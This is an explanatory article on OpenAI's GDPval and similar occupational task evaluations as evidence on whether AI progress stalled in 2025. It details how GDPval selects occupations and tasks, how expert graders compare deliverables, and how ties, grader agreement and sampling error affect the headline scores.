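# GDPval and Other Occupational Task Evaluations as Evidence of AI Progress in 2025

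## The claim that AI progress stalled in 2025, and tests built from real work

In an occupational task evaluation, researchers give an AI model assignments from real jobs and judge its work, usually against what an experienced professional produced for the same request. The assignments might include writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The best known of these evaluations is OpenAI's GDPval, which *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) announced on 25 September 2025. The name alludes to gross domestic product because the assignments come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy.

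OpenAI released GPT-5, which people in the field had awaited for more than two years, seven weeks before it released GDPval. Many commentators took GPT-5's release as a sign that AI progress was slowing or had stopped. GDPval provides more direct evidence about that conclusion than most tests do, but the evidence is much better for some parts of the conclusion than for others.

### The reaction to GPT-5

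GPT-5 is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and observers widely saw each as a radical advance over its predecessor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged them to expect another such advance from GPT-5. At its launch on 7 August 2025, he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o (a successor to GPT-4) to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in anything.

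GPT-5's launch went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, the new system for choosing which version of GPT-5 answers a question malfunctioned, and thousands of users signed a petition to get GPT-4o back. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the model, called the release botched. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete that disputes the stall claim, lists several headlines that soon followed. *New Scientist* wrote that the model's modest gains "suggest AI progress is slowing down", and the *Financial Times* asked "Is AI hitting a wall?"

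Two days after the launch, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised this approach to AI for decades, called GPT-5 "just the latest incremental advance" in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025). Some of his evidence was anecdotal, such as errors that users posted within hours, trouble with the rules of chess, and pictures of objects with mislabelled parts. He also cited benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while Grok 4, a competitor's month-old model, scored 16 percent. Marcus put most weight on an Arizona State University study, which found that the step-by-step reasoning of language models breaks down on problems unlike those in their training data. He thought this explained why one company after another had failed to make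 the leap it was aiming for. He acknowledged some improvement, summarising the situation as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others."

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, offered an explanation for the claimed stall in *The New Yorker* the same month. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a post on his own site about the article, attributes the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies enlarged the models and the body of text, and ability rose with size. By his account, the returns diminished at some point after GPT-4, so from about autumn 2024 the companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular types of task. A 2020 paper had charted how fast models would improve with size, and Newport told an NPR interviewer that after GPT-4 progress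 "fell off that curve and got a lot flatter" (transcript in WUSF's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI*, 2025).

Newport concluded that post-training raises scores on specific benchmarks but no longer brings large leaps in practical ability. In support, he quoted Marcus, who had not heard many companies say that 2025 models were "a lot more useful to them than 2024 models", even though the newer models did better on benchmarks.

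### Three claims under one name

Talk of a wall or a ceiling combined three claims. The strongest is that models had stopped improving. A more careful one is that they were improving only on exam-style tests. The third, which concerns employers more than researchers, is that the improvement had no use at work. The host of the NPR interview introduced it by citing the disappointing GPT-5, an MIT report on the value of AI in the workplace, Altman's remark about a bubble and a dip in technology stocks, all as grounds for the same doubt. But a model can get much better at drafting contracts while a law firm earns nothing from it, because the firm has not changed how it drafts them.

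The claim that models had stopped improving was hard to defend even in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found large improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time. Obsolete cites results on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, fixed 2.8 percent of them and GPT-5 fixed 65 percent.

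The same article also cites estimates from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long programming tasks take a human programmer and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate is nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete interprets the 33-fold increase followed by a 27-fold one as a relative slowdown. That interpretation concedes too much to the claim that progress stalled, because the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29. The length of task therefore doubled about every 6.7 months in the earlier period and about every 6.1 months in the later one. These are rough estimates from three models, so the difference between 6.7 and 6.1 is too uncertain to rely on, but they show no sign of a plateau.

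Much of the disappointment came from what people compared GPT-5 with. Zvi grants that the step from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and those models had already made a good part of the improvement. Most users compared GPT-5 with the best model of the previous month, whereas in 2023 they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Newport may well be right about pretraining. If the gains moved to another stage of training, the curve he was watching would flatten while the models kept getting better.

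Most of the evidence against a plateau consists of benchmark scores, so it does not rule out the claim that models improved only on exams. Seeing more of them will not persuade anyone who suspects that benchmark scores no longer reflect practical ability. The software results are an exception because they come from real bugs and realistic programming tasks, but they cover only one profession.

Commentators who claimed that the improvement had no use at work had two pieces of evidence, both real but weaker than the headlines suggested. One was the MIT report from the Project NANDA group, which found that 95 percent of organisations saw no effect on profit and loss from their formal investments in AI (Fortune, 2025). The same report found that workers at more than 90 percent of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval, while only 40 percent of companies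 had official subscriptions. So employees had found some use for the models, even if most companies' formal investments had not affected profits.

The other was a randomised trial by METR (2025) with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. When the developers could use AI tools, their tasks took 19 percent longer, although they believed the tools were speeding them up. This weakens the case for inferring usefulness from users' enthusiasm, including in those personal chatbot accounts. METR presents the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. Neither study compares an older model with a newer one, so neither can show whether the improvement between them was useful. Marcus himself left the matter open in *GPT-5 hot take*, his early response to the model, where he wrote, "Lots of questions TBD about real-world performance."

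### What exam scores leave out

An exam-style benchmark is a list of questions with known answers, which a program can usually mark. MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) led with such results, including 94.6 percent on AIME 2025 and, for the most powerful version of the model, 88.4 percent on GPQA. One would expect these excellent scores even if models were improving only on exams, so they are not evidence against that view.

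The scores also don't measure progress evenly over time. GPT-3 scored 44 percent on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86, a gain of 42 points that no later model could repeat, however good it was, because only 14 points remained. Researchers call this saturation. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* writer which benchmarks showed the slowdown, he named MMLU and a coding test, HumanEval, on which scores had gone from 0 to 67 to 93.4 percent. Saturation makes progress look slower than it is. Post-training can make it look faster, if a company refines its model on the kinds of questions a popular benchmark contains, and readers can't separate the two effects from the final percentage.

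Office work also takes a different form from exam questions. An exam question supplies everything in a few lines and has one right answer, while an office assignment may begin with a folder of spreadsheets and end in a slide deck that somebody has to present. Several different decks could all be good, and a deck with correct figures can still be useless because its text runs off the page. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's test, reports that professionals who judge such work often consider its structure, style, format and relevance, which GPQA scores don't measure, as well as its correctness.

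Exam scores are even weaker evidence of usefulness at work, because they don't compare a model's work with an employee's. An employer wants to know whether the model's memo is as good as the one a member of staff would have written, and the percentage of physics questions it answers correctly doesn't show that. A model could have excellent exam results and still be useless at work. Figures on adoption and profit are more relevant, but they lag behind improvements in the models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy, because regulations, procedures and habits had to change first. Poor returns in 2025 were therefore compatible with very capable models.

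### From jobs to a trend

OpenAI says it created GDPval to track how well its own and other companies' models perform on economically valuable, real-world tasks. It wanted to base discussion of future AI improvement on evidence "rather than guesswork" before widespread adoption could supply that evidence.

OpenAI had used a test of this kind before it gave one a public name. Its GPT-5 announcement mentions, well below the exam scores, an internal benchmark of knowledge work in over 40 occupations, on which the model was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases. The description fits GDPval. Other researchers had built or were building tests from freelance projects and office work, and the procedure is broadly the same in all of them:

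1. The researchers choose jobs. This choice limits what the final score can stand for: GDPval includes only occupations that consist mostly of work on a computer, so it has nothing to say about plumbing.
2. They choose tasks within each job. In GDPval, people who have done the job for years write requests based on their own past work and attach the files that a colleague would need.
3. They collect deliverables. A deliverable is the finished work product that a task asks for, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck. A professional makes one, and each model makes its own from the same request and files.
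4. Somebody judges the deliverables. That can be another professional from the same occupation, who does not know which deliverable came from a person, or it can be an AI model that imitates such a professional. Some tests use a written list of criteria.
5. The researchers turn the verdicts into a score, for instance the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable was at least as good as the professional's.
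6. They repeat all this for models of different ages and plot the scores against the release dates.

The stall debate lacked a plot like this one. If models had improved only on exams, the line for work tasks should be flat or nearly flat from older models to newer ones. A rising line would be strong evidence against that view if the tasks resemble real work and the judges are reliable. It would be weaker evidence about use at work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their requests come with the full context, whereas people in real jobs often have to work out what the task is.

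GDPval's first round tested seven models, four of them made by OpenAI. The oldest is GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced on 13 May 2024 as a flagship model for text, sound and images. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) describes them as part of a series trained to think for longer before responding. Such models are called reasoning models. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, combines a fast model with a reasoning model.

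The other three came from OpenAI's competitors. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, which Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) announced. Elon Musk's company xAI unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported the next day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, two days before GPT-5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) presents it as an upgrade to an existing model and promises larger improvements within weeks. With only one model from each competitor, the first round could show how their models compared in the summer of 2025, but not how fast each company had improved. Any trend had to come from OpenAI's own models, over the fifteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

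## How GDPval selects occupations and tasks

OpenAI chose GDPval's contents from the top down: sectors of the US economy, then occupations within each sector, then individual assignments.

### From sectors to occupations

OpenAI included the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together they make up about three quarters of GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out the other sectors because of their budget.

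Within each sector, GDPval selects the five occupations with the highest total pay among those that consist mostly of digital work. Total pay is the number of people in an occupation multiplied by their average salary, so a large occupation with moderate salaries can rank above a small one with very high salaries. GDPval assigns each occupation to the one sector that employs the most people in that occupation. This rule oddly places private detectives in retail, along with general and operations managers, who run businesses of every kind.

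The total is 44 occupations instead of 45 because retail has only four. Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain why retail lacks a fifth, but one of the four is private detectives, who earn so little in total that OpenAI had probably run out of retail occupations that were digital enough.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Total pay of the chosen occupations, per year | Highest and lowest total pay among them |
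|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate and leasing | 13.8% | $62 billion | Property managers ($25 billion), concierges ($1.8 billion) |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | Compliance officers ($34 billion), recreation workers ($12 billion) |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | Production supervisors ($51 billion), mechanical engineers ($32 billion) |
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | Software developers ($239 billion), project management specialists ($109 billion) |
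| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586 billion | Registered nurses ($323 billion), medical secretaries ($38 billion) |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | Financial managers ($148 billion), financial analysts ($40 billion) |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | General and operations managers ($477 billion), private detectives ($2.4 billion) |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | Non-technical sales representatives ($103 billion), order clerks ($3.9 billion) |
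| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | Producers and directors ($17 billion), film and video editors ($2.4 billion) |

Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. This figure covers all their work, including what nurses, shipping clerks and police supervisors do away from a desk, so it is not an estimate of the value of work that a model could take over.

### What counts as digital

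OpenAI decided which occupations were digital enough using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. It told GPT-4o to label each task 0 if it was "primarily manual/physical" and 1 if it was "primarily digital/knowledge work". An occupation's digital score is the share of its tasks labeled 1, weighted by how frequent, important and relevant each task is. Occupations needed a score of at least 0.60.

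Counter and rental clerks narrowly qualified, with a score of 0.639. GPT-4o labelled ten of their 16 O*NET tasks as digital, including answering the telephone and advising customers on the use and care of merchandise. It labelled the other six as physical, including greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent. The distinction between advising customers and discussing merchandise with them seems arbitrary. Each digital task has a weight of more than 0.05, so the occupation would have fallen below the threshold if any one of them had been labelled physical.

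Only two of the selected occupations, counter clerks and recreation workers, score below 0.70, so a threshold somewhat stricter than 60 percent would have changed the selection little. OpenAI calls 60 percent a starting point.

A bigger problem is that the score tends to count conversation as digital work, because the only other label is manual. That probably explains why customer service representatives score 1.00 and registered nurses 0.81. But GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, so some of the work that qualifies an occupation for the test can't appear in it.

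Patwardhan and colleagues also compared the digital scores with a classification of work developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Occupations with higher scores involved more non-routine cognitive work and less manual work. This supports the rough order of the occupations, but not the idea that 81 percent of nursing is done on a computer.

### Who writes the tasks and who checks them

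OpenAI recruited people from each occupation to write its tasks. Applicants needed at least four years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. About one in ten was accepted. Those recruited had 14 years of experience on average, and most were based in the United States, Britain or Canada. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the National Park Service.

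OpenAI also looked for a history of promotions and management responsibility, so the task writers are probably more accomplished than most people in their occupations. They also produced the human deliverables for the tasks they wrote, which makes the comparison demanding for the models.

OpenAI describes the deliverables as either existing pieces of work or similarly constructed ones. So a GDPval task resembles work its writer has done, but it isn't always an unaltered assignment from the writer's job.

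Every task then went through several checks. OpenAI's models looked for requests that didn't fit the occupation, didn't involve a computer, lacked files or seemed to need only about five minutes' work. Writers could overrule these warnings. At least three people also reviewed each task, and the average was five reviews:

1. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements.
2. Somebody from the occupation judged whether the task was representative, and whether another member of the occupation could complete it with the context provided.
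3. A further expert went back and forth with the writer until the task met OpenAI's standards.

Most reviewers came from the same pool as the writers. Their review should catch broken or unrealistic tasks. It also makes the tasks more self-contained than ordinary work, since a reviewer would send back any request that only people inside the writer's old company could understand.

### One task in full: a stage plot for a touring band

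The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs GDPval's public tasks on new models, reproduces the whole request for one audio and video technician task. The model must act as the technician for a nationally touring band whose management needs a stage plot, a diagram that each venue receives before the band arrives to set up.

The request describes five musicians and what each needs:

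- The two main vocalists wear in-ear monitors, earpieces through which performers hear the music. A splitter on each vocalist's microphone line sends one signal to the earpieces and another to the venue's main sound desk. Both vocalists also want to hear their voices from the monitors in front of them.
- The drummer sings as well, but without earpieces. The drummer needs a microphone and a wedge, which is a loudspeaker on the floor that points at the performer, at about the ten o'clock position. Both vocalists' voices go into that wedge.
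- The guitarist doesn't sing and wants a wedge that plays the guitar.
- The bassist doesn't sing either, but wants a microphone for talking and a wedge with a little extra bass. The bassist also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs a DI box, a small device that connects an instrument to the sound system.

The request also specifies where the amplifiers go. It doesn't require extra microphones for the drums and other instruments, because each venue will handle those.

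The model must produce a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom. The page must show icons for the amplifiers, DI boxes, splitters, microphones, drum kit and monitors in the right places, with each musician's title next to their microphone and wedge. Input and output lists go side by side at the top, and their numbers must match the equipment on the stage. The wedges must run counterclockwise from stage right.

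Following the instruction about the wedges takes some knowledge of the trade. Stage right is the performer's right when facing the audience, so it is on the left of this page. A model that puts it on the right will draw a mirror image of the stage, which may look professional but would mislead the crew at every venue.

The request isn't completely clear, either. It seems to place the drum kit "center down stage", which would mean close to the audience, where few bands put a drummer. A technician at work would ask the band, but a model in GDPval can't ask and has to choose an interpretation.

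Other tasks require less invention. In one example from a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write an illustrated procedure for handling reservations. One attached file lists the steps and another contains the screenshots, so most of the work is organising and formatting.

Many other tasks require research. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) put the share at over half. In one example, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list, and the model has to look up the World Health Organization standards the quote must meet.

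Because the test requires web access, it changes slightly over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of tasks assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still ahead, and a model can now look up what happened. Models tested later may therefore have a small advantage, but 5 percent of tasks is too few to explain a large rise in scores.

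### How representative the tasks are

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has released the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five for each occupation. It calls these 220 tasks the gold subset, and its published scores are based only on them.

Patwardhan and colleagues list representative breadth among GDPval's advantages and support this by comparing the gold subset with O*NET at three levels of detail. The subset includes 26 of 41 general work activities (63 percent), such as analysing information, and 25 of 35 skills (71 percent), but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks (14 percent). The figure of 1,470 almost certainly covers just the 44 GDPval occupations, not the whole database, because it works out at about 33 tasks per occupation. If so, the gold subset includes an average of about five of the tasks listed for each occupation.

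So the claim of breadth holds for general kinds of activity, but not for everything that a nurse or a lawyer does in a year. The experts gave the gold tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, which is good evidence that each task resembles real work in its occupation. But the five tasks for an occupation can still leave out most of the job.

Five tasks are also far too few for conclusions about a single occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, GLM 5.2, on the gold subset, with another AI model as the judge. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the professional on four of the five software development tasks, or 80 percent. Repeatedly resampling the five tasks, to see how much this result depended on which tasks were in the set, gave a 95 percent interval of 40 to 100 percent.

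An average over all 220 tasks is much steadier, but it gives every occupation the same weight. Concierges contribute as many tasks as general and operations managers, whose combined pay is about 265 times as large. The ten real estate and information occupations supply 23 percent of the tasks but earn 3 percent of the total pay.

Zeinali and colleagues note that equal weights reflect how OpenAI sampled the tasks, not the economic scale of the sectors. They instead weight each sector by its share of GDP and each occupation within it by employment. One could also weight occupations by pay, which would raise registered nurses from 2 percent of the total to 11 percent. There is no single correct choice of weights. But because GDPval uses equal weights, a model that matches the professionals on half of its comparisons may not be able to do half of the work in these occupations, measured by either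 hours or value.

These problems affect comparisons between models less, because every model gets the same tasks. If a new model does better than an old one in most of the occupations, it will score higher overall under any reasonable set of weights. The weights would matter if the gains came from only a few occupations.

### How long the tasks take

Several figures for the length of GDPval's tasks are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse.

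| Figure | Which tasks | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 7 hours | Not stated | Introduction to the GDPval paper |
| Mean of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) | Gold subset | The paper's analysis of speed and cost |
| Mean of 9.49 hours, median of 5 | Gold subset | The paper's summary of task characteristics |
| Mean of 8.63 hours, median of 4 | Full set | The paper's summary of task characteristics |
| Median of 2.34 hours | Gold subset | New recordings by Zeinali and colleagues |

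The 7-hour figure is presumably 404 minutes rounded up. The paper gives two averages for the same 220 tasks, 6.7 hours in one part and 9.49 hours in another. That difference is harder to explain, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures.

A few very long tasks raise both means, so neither describes a typical task well. The longest task takes 100 hours in the gold set and 605 hours in the full set. Half of the gold tasks take five hours or less, and a quarter take less than two and a half.

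OpenAI's times are also estimates. The experts reported how long each task would take in real life, and reviewers from the same occupation corrected errors. Zeinali and colleagues recorded how long experts took to do the gold tasks without AI, and their median is less than half of OpenAI's. Perhaps the task writers overestimated, or perhaps people work faster from a finished request than on the original job, where they first had to find out what somebody wanted. The difference doesn't affect which deliverable is better, but it matters for claims about time saved. If a professional needs half as long as OpenAI assumed, the most time a model can save is also halved.

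### What GDPval leaves out

The choice of occupations excludes most manual jobs. Within the chosen occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude physical tasks and any task that requires communication between people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but would struggle to write down. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* mentions further omissions that aren't tasks, such as going to meetings and building trust with clients over time.

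The requests come with the full context, a limitation that Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge and that critics have emphasized most. Brand and Burnham contrast this with office work, where an employee deals with many applications, files and tasks at once. They also suspect that removing confidential details makes the data simpler than it would be at work.

A complete request would favour the models, because it gives them background that the professional who wrote the task already had. In a real office, a model would often have to manage without that background.

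The experts who judged the deliverables provided some evidence against this objection. They rated 89 percent of the gold tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life, and only 3 percent as overspecified. But these ratings apply to requests that somebody has already written, and much of the difficulty can come before the request is written. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

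Patwardhan and colleagues tested the value of this context by rewriting the requests to leave out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new requests were on average 42 percent as long as the originals. Expert graders judged GPT-5's deliverables, and the model did worse than with the full requests. It struggled in particular to work out the context.

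The experiment supports the objection, but it has limits. It used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its results aren't comparable with GDPval's main scores. It also doesn't show how well a person would have handled the shortened requests. A lawyer from another firm might have struggled with them too, and would probably have called someone for clarification. The experiment tested only GPT-5, so it can't show whether newer models handle vague requests better than older ones.

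*LHAW* (2026), a later study using other tests, gives a better idea of what happens when information is missing. It removed information from the tasks of three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, and performance fell on all three. When the agents could ask a user questions, they generally recovered part of the loss. On one software test, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 points to 91 percent, recovering the full loss, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from asking.

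The kind of missing information also matters. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents' completion rate was 57 percentage points lower when the goal was missing or ambiguous than when they had full instructions. In some of the incomplete runs, the agent stopped to ask for what it needed, as a sensible employee often would. Missing or ambiguous context mainly made the agents use more computation.

So the objection is right about the level of GDPval's scores, because a model that does well with a complete request will do less well when it has to guess parts of the request, and GDPval's format doesn't allow it to ask. The objection is weaker against a rising trend, which would be misleading only if newer models got better at carrying out clear instructions without getting any better at working out unclear ones. OpenAI's experiment can't rule this out, but it would be surprising.

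Carrying out clear instructions is also valuable, provided that somebody writes them. Brand and Burnham expect very high scores on tests like GDPval to mean that people spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking them, not that whole jobs can run without people.

OpenAI replies that GDPval is "an early step" and that future versions will include more interaction and more ambiguous tasks. That reasonably explains the narrow scope of a first version, but OpenAI is also conceding the objection, and the 2025 scores still aren't evidence about ambiguous work. The 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues still describes 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, the same size as the original set.

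## How experts compare deliverables and how the score is computed

OpenAI pays people from each occupation to compare a model's GDPval deliverable with the professional's and decide which is better, because the tasks have no answer key.

### One comparison from start to finish

The 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues illustrates the procedure with the task from the golf club in Hawaii. The expert grader, who has also worked as a concierge, sees the request, the file of steps, the file of screenshots and two unlabeled PDFs. The concierge who wrote the task made one PDF, and GPT-5 made the other.

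The grader decides which PDF better fulfils the request. For this task, that could mean checking that no step is missing, that each screenshot is next to the right step, and that the document works both in print and on a screen, as requested. The grader then ranks the PDFs or calls them equally good, and explains why in writing. OpenAI knows the source of each PDF and records the verdict as a win, tie or loss for the model.

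Epoch AI says graders compared two deliverables at a time, but the first version of the GDPval paper says two or more, so graders may sometimes have ranked several models' work at once.

A comparison takes over an hour on average. A grader's first comparison on a task takes 109 minutes, presumably because the grader has to read all the files before judging. An hour is enough time to check a spreadsheet's formulas as well as its appearance, but the average doesn't measure how graders divided their time.

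Graders had to meet the same experience requirement as the task writers and complete a questionnaire about their occupation. OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour, regardless of how the models performed. No one who wrote the paper graded any work.

### From verdicts to a score

A model will produce different deliverables if given the same request twice, and two graders may disagree about either one. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had each model do every task three times and had three graders judge each attempt. This gave nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks.

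Evaluating seven models required 13,860 comparisons. At an hour each, the comparisons would take one person more than six and a half years of full-time work and cost at least $550,000, though ranking several deliverables in one sitting may have reduced both the time and the cost. The expense is the main reason OpenAI also built an automated grader.

The verdicts give three basic rates:

- The wins-or-ties rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's deliverable better than or equal to the professional's. This is GDPval's headline score.
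- The clear-win rate leaves out the ties.
- The loss rate is the share in which the professional's deliverable was better, so it equals 100 percent minus the wins-or-ties rate.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives GPT-5 a wins-or-ties rate of 38.8 percent and a clear-win rate of 35.5 percent. The 3.3-point difference is the share of ties, and the loss rate is 61.2 percent. OpenAI also lists a "no ties" score of 37.1 percent without explaining how it calculated it. Counting each tie as half a win would give almost the same number.

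Readers can't always tell which rate a source is using. Epoch AI's chart of GDPval results shows the win rate by default but can also show wins plus ties. In their analysis of speed and cost, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often graders rated the model's deliverable better, but the 39.0 percent they give for GPT-5 matches its rate of wins plus ties.

All these rates are shares of comparisons, not tasks. A model could score 39 percent by winning every comparison on 39 percent of the tasks and losing the rest, or by winning three or four of the nine comparisons on every task. The headline score doesn't distinguish between these cases, but an employer would care about the difference, because the first model is dependable on some tasks and the second is unreliable on all of them.

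### Why parity isn't always 50 percent

A model is at parity when it wins as often as it loses. Without ties, its wins-or-ties rate at parity is 50 percent. Ties push that rate above 50 percent, because the headline score counts all of them in the model's favour.

If two competitors are equally good and a share *t* of their comparisons are ties, they split the rest evenly and each wins (1 − *t*)/2 of all comparisons. Each therefore has a wins-or-ties rate of (1 − *t*)/2 + *t*, which is 50 percent plus half the share of ties.

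| Share of ties | Clear wins at parity | Wins or ties at parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.3% (GPT-5) | 48.4% | 51.7% |
| 10% | 45% | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 35% | 65% |

Ties count toward both competitors' scores, so if a fifth of comparisons are ties, both can score 60 percent against each other. With the same share of ties, a model that scores 50 percent has won 30 percent of comparisons and lost 50 percent, which is well short of parity.

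In their poster, Patwardhan and colleagues draw a "50% parity line" for wins plus ties. That line is too low, because a model with equal wins and losses scores above 50 percent if there are any ties. The error is under two points for GPT-5 but larger for GPT-5.2, which tied far more often. Comparing wins with losses directly avoids the problem, as does counting each tie as half a win, which always puts parity at 50 percent.

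### How often graders agree

To measure inter-rater agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number *H*: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders of the same deliverable is

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

GDPval scores the agreement between two graders as 1 if their verdicts are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if one is a tie and the other is a win or a loss. It averages these scores over every pair of graders for a deliverable, and then over all the deliverables. The result is 70.8 percent, rounded to 71, and excludes 12 tasks that the automated grader couldn't handle reliably.

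If there were no ties, an average agreement of 71 percent would mean that all three graders agreed on about 56 percent of deliverables and split two against one on the other 44 percent. A unanimous verdict scores 1, and a split scores one third because only one of the three pairs of graders matches. The real shares will differ somewhat because a few verdicts are ties.

Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If two graders ignored the deliverables and each picked the model's at random 39 percent of the time, they would still agree in 52 percent of cases (0.39² + 0.61²). For a model that wins one comparison in eight, they would agree in 78 percent. Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is partly because graders could more easily tell those models' work from a professional's, and partly because they seldom preferred it.

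Raw agreement percentages are hard to interpret without a correction for chance. Researchers usually make this correction with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues call these statistics "less directly applicable" because GDPval's verdicts are ordered scores, but this is a weak reason because Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which asked 105 researchers to compare research ideas written by language models, computed alpha by counting each tie as half a vote for each side. Alpha was about 0.60, although raw agreement on overall quality was only 56.8 percent.

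Still, the 71 percent agreement rate probably reflects the difficulty of the question more than carelessness. *MKA* (2026), another evaluation of AI on professional tasks, applied GDPval's formula to much narrower judgments about whether a deliverable passed or failed a single criterion. People agreed 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent expected by chance. They can agree that a memo has the required table and still disagree about whether the table matters more than a clearer summary.

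### What disagreement does to the score

A single GDPval verdict is weak evidence of which deliverable is better. OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and they preferred GPT-5's deliverable in 23 percent of their ratings. GPT-5 loses about 61 of every 100 comparisons, so a second expert would reverse about 14 of those losses.

In every 100 comparisons, a second expert should also reverse about 14 of GPT-5's wins, because the order of the two graders is arbitrary. GPT-5 has about 39 wins and ties per 100, so more than a third of them would become losses. The two kinds of reversal add up to 28 disagreements in 100, or 72 percent agreement, which is almost exactly what Patwardhan and colleagues measured.

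Averaging greatly reduces the effect of random grading errors. In a simple model where every comparison is equally hard, 71 percent agreement means each grader has about an 82 percent chance of giving the verdict most experts would give. A majority of three graders would give that verdict about 92 percent of the time, and most of the random errors cancel over 1,980 comparisons.

Random grading errors pull a score towards 50 percent, so they don't cancel completely. Suppose most experts would prefer the model's deliverable on 30 percent of tasks. Graders who are right 82 percent of the time would report a score of about 37 percent, because they would mistake more losses for wins than wins for losses. If the true figure rose to 70 percent, they would report about 63 percent, so an improvement of 40 points would look like one of 26.

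The real pattern must be more complicated, since graders agree more about weak models. But the calculation shows that a constant amount of random disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller and can't produce a rising trend. A change in what graders reward, or in how well models cater to it, would be a more serious problem.

### Sampling error

The 220 gold tasks are a small sample of the work in these occupations, and another 220 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much difference to expect. Treating each task as a single yes-or-no result, with 39 percent of them going to the model, gives

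√(0.39 × 0.61 / 220) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points.

A 95 percent interval would then run from about 33 to 45 percent. That width is a rough upper bound, because each task's result is an average of nine verdicts and often falls between 0 and 100 percent.

Treating all 1,980 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too low because the nine verdicts on each task share the same request and the same human deliverable. An unusually weak human deliverable makes all nine more favorable to the model. If the correlation between them is roughly 0.4, as estimated from the agreement figure, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

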